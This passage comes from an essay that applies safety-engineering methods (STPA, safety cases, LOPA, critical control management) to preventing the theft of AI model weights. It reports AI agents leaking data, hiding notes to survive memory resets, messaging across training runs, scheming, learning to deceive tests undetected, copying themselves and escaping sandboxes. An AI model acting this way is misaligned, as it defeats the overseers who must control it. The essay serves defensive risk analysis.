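| Quantified barrier analysis | How often people will try to steal the weights, and what share of attempts will get past every barrier |

### Interactions between working parts

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is based on the idea that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. Engineers in aviation, rail and defence use it to study whole systems, including the managers and staff. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to an AI agent that helps a company's researchers and might leak the company's secret code. Model weights could leave by many of the same routes, though a limit on outgoing data would catch them more easily because they take up far more space than code.

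The analysis has four stages:

1. List the losses to avoid and the dangerous conditions that could cause them. Mylius concentrated on the loss of intellectual property, and on the agent transmitting sensitive data to outsiders.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls whom, and what feedback they get. Mylius's diagram includes the agent, the models that monitor it, a human auditor and the team that can shut it down.
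3. Take each order in the diagram and consider four ways it could be unsafe: nobody gives it, somebody gives it when they shouldn't, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why each of these might happen.

In one of Mylius's scenarios, the team detects an attempted theft but delays the order to shut the agent down because research leaders want an important job finished. The team believes closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to insist on it being shut down. The data gets out even though the alarm and the off switch both work.

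A bowtie would probably list "shutdown" as a control without further detail. Once STPA has exposed the delay, CCM is a good way to fix it. The company could require a shutdown within five minutes, let the security manager order it without permission, and hold a drill every month. The scenario also counts against ICMM's advice that line managers should own critical controls, because the line manager at an AI company may be the research leader who wants the job finished.

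In another scenario, engineers reset the agent's memory between tasks, but the agent leaves itself notes in files it is allowed to edit. A year later, OpenAI disclosed a similar case in which models in supposedly separate training runs exchanged messages through an internal software store. This match is encouraging for STPA, but it is only one, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same problems.

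STPA competes with CCM mainly for experts' time. It produces a long list of unsafe orders, whereas CCM is meant to focus managers on a few controls. But STPA may not take much time. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial concerned keeping Google's services running, and Mylius's AI example used a published sketch instead of a real company's systems. Nobody has yet shown that STPA finds dangers an AI company's own staff had overlooked. Mylius suggests having one or two people try it on a single threat, which seems well worth the money.

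### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

For weight theft, the main claim might be that the chance of anyone copying the weights out of a particular data centre is acceptably low. The company would split this into claims about outsiders, employees and the model itself, and support each with evidence, such as the results of staged break-ins. Reviewers would look for "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt the argument. One might be that the testers had two weeks, while a foreign intelligence service could take two years. The company has to answer each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk.

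Safety cases and CCM work well together. The results of control checks are evidence for the safety case's claims, and a failed check should prompt a review of its argument. A safety case can also cover safeguards that CCM tends to leave off its list of critical controls, such as trained refusal.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) warn that the main dangers in making such arguments are complacency and confirmation bias. Both have long experience of safety-critical systems and were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They think AI developers define the system too narrowly, including the algorithm but not the people and services around it. For example, a safety case about weight theft that covered only the servers would miss the risk from an engineer with a laptop. They also think red teaming and similar black-box tests give very low confidence.

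Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aviation raises a harder problem for CCM. They write that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements, and that the failures came from the requirements themselves. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers had not dealt with what would happen if a single sensor failed. In mining, by contrast, ICMM attributed most of its members' fatal incidents in 2025 to poor execution. AI companies' recent failures look more like aviation's. If that continues, a company could verify its controls perfectly against the wrong standard.

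Google DeepMind has published a safety case that shows how hard the argument is to get right. It claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. To do so, the model would need both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that it lacked the necessary abilities. Six outsiders each spent about a day a week for three months examining this argument with Bloomfield and Rushby's method. Their review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), praises the company for publishing the case but finds large gaps:

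- It did not define "severe harm".
- It did not specify whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- It did not say how long the argument would stay valid, although developers were actively trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence it relied on.

The reviewers also disputed that severe harm requires stealth. They cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. Their other main example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls below the $1 billion threshold they had set for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike example is enough to support their objection, because a malicious update could have done the same damage.

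The reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the case to decide anything. Feakins and colleagues similarly complain that developers mostly use AI safety cases to argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. In older industries, engineers start a safety case during design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. CCM would help after release, when its checks would show whether the evidence still held.

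### Putting a number on each barrier

Chemical companies often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that each barrier fails:

Accidents per year = initiating events per year × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ ...

Suppose somebody makes one serious attempt a year to steal a model's weights, and each of three barriers independently fails one time in ten. The expected number of thefts is 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, or one every 1,000 years. If the company's limit is one every 10,000 years, it needs another barrier at least as good as the others. CCM has no equivalent calculation, so a company could have all its critical controls working as intended and still need another one.

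Somebody also has to set the limit. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly do this in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code gives a tolerable frequency for an AI catastrophe.

The multiplication works only if the barriers are independent of one another and of whatever started the event. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016), a presentation from Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, gives the example of the Buncefield fuel depot, where a tank overflowed and exploded in 2005. Before the accident, operators both controlled the filling and carried out the checks meant to catch mistakes. Under LOPA's rules, an AI company likewise couldn't count access permissions and alarms as two barriers if one team of administrators managed both.

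*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, points out that even a fully independent barrier can be inadequate if it acts too late. For example, an alarm does not prevent the theft of model weights if it goes off after they have been taken.

Companies often get failure rates wrong, even with decades of data. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), the first two of whom helped to invent the method, complain in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that analysts pick failure rates from published lists without checking that their own equipment achieves them. For example, several companies found that their relief valves, which release gas before a vessel bursts, failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But workers had left a shut-off valve next to the relief valve closed about 1% to 4% of the time, even where a tag marked it as one to keep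 open. An analyst who counted only the relief valve could underestimate the chance of failure by a factor of about 40.

An AI company could make the same mistake with a limit on outgoing data. The limit might stop 99.9% of large transfers when it is on, but if engineers switch it off for maintenance 4% of the time, it fails about 4% of the time.

CCM would supply some of the missing data, because its checks record how often each control is off or below standard. Bridges and colleagues say companies should treat every failed barrier they find as a near miss. They think a healthy plant would report 20 to 100 near misses for every actual loss, but estimate that the industry reports about two.

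For AI, there isn't even a published list to copy from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the numbers are hard to get. AI has little history of failures. An engineer can estimate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. The model may also fail in ways its designers never considered.

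Thieves make this worse because they choose where to attack. A barrier that stopped 99% of past attempts may stop far fewer once thieves have studied it. A scientific committee criticised the US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment partly for failing to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*).

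Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using broad bands, such as "between 1% and 10%", instead of exact probabilities. This is a more honest way to express uncertainty, but the uncertainty grows when the probabilities are multiplied. If three barriers each have a failure probability in that band, the chance that all of them fail is anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. A company could use such a range to see that one barrier is not enough, but not to show that it has met a strict limit.

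Chambers warns that working on the numbers can distract engineers from looking for barriers against the errors they have identified. For now, an AI company should use LOPA as a rough check on whether it has enough controls and spend most of its effort on finding and testing controls.

### When engineers don't understand the hazard

All four methods come from industries where engineers understand the hazard fairly well and have learned from past accidents what to look for, and where the hazard doesn't change much. Frontier AI has none of these advantages, and some catastrophes would leave nobody able to learn from them.

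Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, considers this problem for AGI in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). AGI here means AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself. Byrnes's colleagues at the firm built part of the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They couldn't test it there beforehand, but it worked the first time.

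Engineers can succeed without a second chance. According to Byrnes, they do it by knowing exactly what a device must do and in what conditions, and by understanding its parts well enough to predict how the whole will perform. They then check those predictions against extensive test data, which can reveal something the theory left out.

Byrnes argues that nobody can do this for AGI. Engineers can write a specification for a bridge, but nobody in 1994 could have written one for Jeff Bezos, because much of what made Amazon valuable did not exist yet. An AGI would likewise be valuable because it could create things nobody could specify in advance. AGIs would also have to behave well the first time they had the chance to take power permanently, without a rehearsal. Byrnes therefore considers the engineers' practices essential but has no idea how to apply them to AGI.

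One response is to specify only what the AI must never do. Byrnes answers that a smart AI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, and that making it follow the spirit of the list is the same unsolved problem as making it good. This argument is convincing for rules that the AI has to choose to obey, but weaker for barriers like a cap on outgoing data, which applies regardless of the model's goals. Still, people can only block the routes they think of, and a very capable model might persuade an employee to carry the weights out.

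A commenter on the post suggested making AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks first. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a dry indoor track when people will drive it fast in cold rain. Gradual progress doesn't reassure Byrnes either. If a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Byrnes argued, setting off one a tenth as powerful won't show whether the full-sized bomb is safe.

The bomb comparison fits a takeover by AGI better than it fits weight theft. When today's models escape from sandboxes, the escapes expose weak barriers while the damage is still limited, and a company can strengthen them before it trains a more capable model. Byrnes also expects AGI to be something other than a language model, so his argument is mostly about systems that don't exist yet.

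A former ExxonMobil engineer reaches a bleaker conclusion in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, December 2025). The engineer distinguishes evident failures, like a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, like a flat spare in the boot. Tests sometimes catch a model deceiving people, which makes the failure evident. If developers then train the model to pass those tests, it may learn to deceive without getting caught, which would make the failure hidden.

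The engineer doubts that anyone could contain a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and so favours not building one until people know how to do it safely. As a very rough estimate, an international ban would cut the risk of extinction by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. Starting from 5%, the lower of two median estimates in a 2023 survey of AI experts, that would leave a risk of between one in 2,000 and one in 20,000. During the Manhattan Project, when scientists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton would have quit if the chance had been above three in a million. Even a risk of one in 20,000 is about 17 times that limit.

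CCM allows this conclusion, since ICMM tells companies to consider eliminating an event before choosing controls for it. But an AI company would have to decide whether to give up its most valuable future product, which its rivals could build anyway.

### Checking before the accident

CCM's defenders can fairly reply that it involves checking for hidden failures before an accident happens, much as a driver might check the pressure in the spare tyre before a long trip.

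If three independent controls protect a model's weights and each fails 5% of the time, staff who test all three every week will find about eight failures a year. All three will fail in the same week only about once in 150 years. The company can learn a lot about its controls without losing the weights, provided the controls don't share a cause of failure and the tests resemble a real attack.

| Threat to the weights | How much the checks help | Reason |
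|---|---|---|
| A thief who uses known methods | A lot | Testers can repeat those methods after every change |
| A thief who invents a new method | Somewhat | Testers may not think of it, but a limit on outgoing data works against many methods |
| A current model that tries to copy itself | A lot for access limits, much less for its training | A limit works the same way in a test, but the model may recognise the test and behave differently |
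| A future model far more capable than its testers | Very little | It may find a route that nobody has listed, and one success could be irreversible |

The reply therefore holds for human thieves and for most of what current models can do. It gets weaker as models improve, because a check shows only that a control withstood the attacks testers could devise. Retesting after each release helps only until a model can devise attacks that its testers can't.

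### False assurance

Passing every check could make an AI company less safe if managers take that as a reason to release a more dangerous model or give it more access. Feakins and colleagues describe a similar problem in safety engineering called "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made.

Precise numbers can be misleading in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby separate how safe a system appears to be from how confident people should be in that assessment. Suppose a company calculates a one in 10,000 chance of weight theft each year and is 95% confident in its analysis. In the other 5% of cases, it has missed something important and the true chance is one in ten. The overall chance is:

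0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0051

That is about one in 200, or 50 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Making the known barriers twice as reliable would cut the overall chance by only about 1%, while halving the chance that the company had missed something would cut it almost in half. In this example, the company would gain far more from an STPA study or a hostile outside review than from making its existing checks stricter.

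The company should also stop a release if any critical control fails. Even if every check passes, whoever approves the release would need a separate argument that the controls cover the right dangers and suit the model's current abilities. If nobody can make that argument for a much more capable model, the company should not release it.
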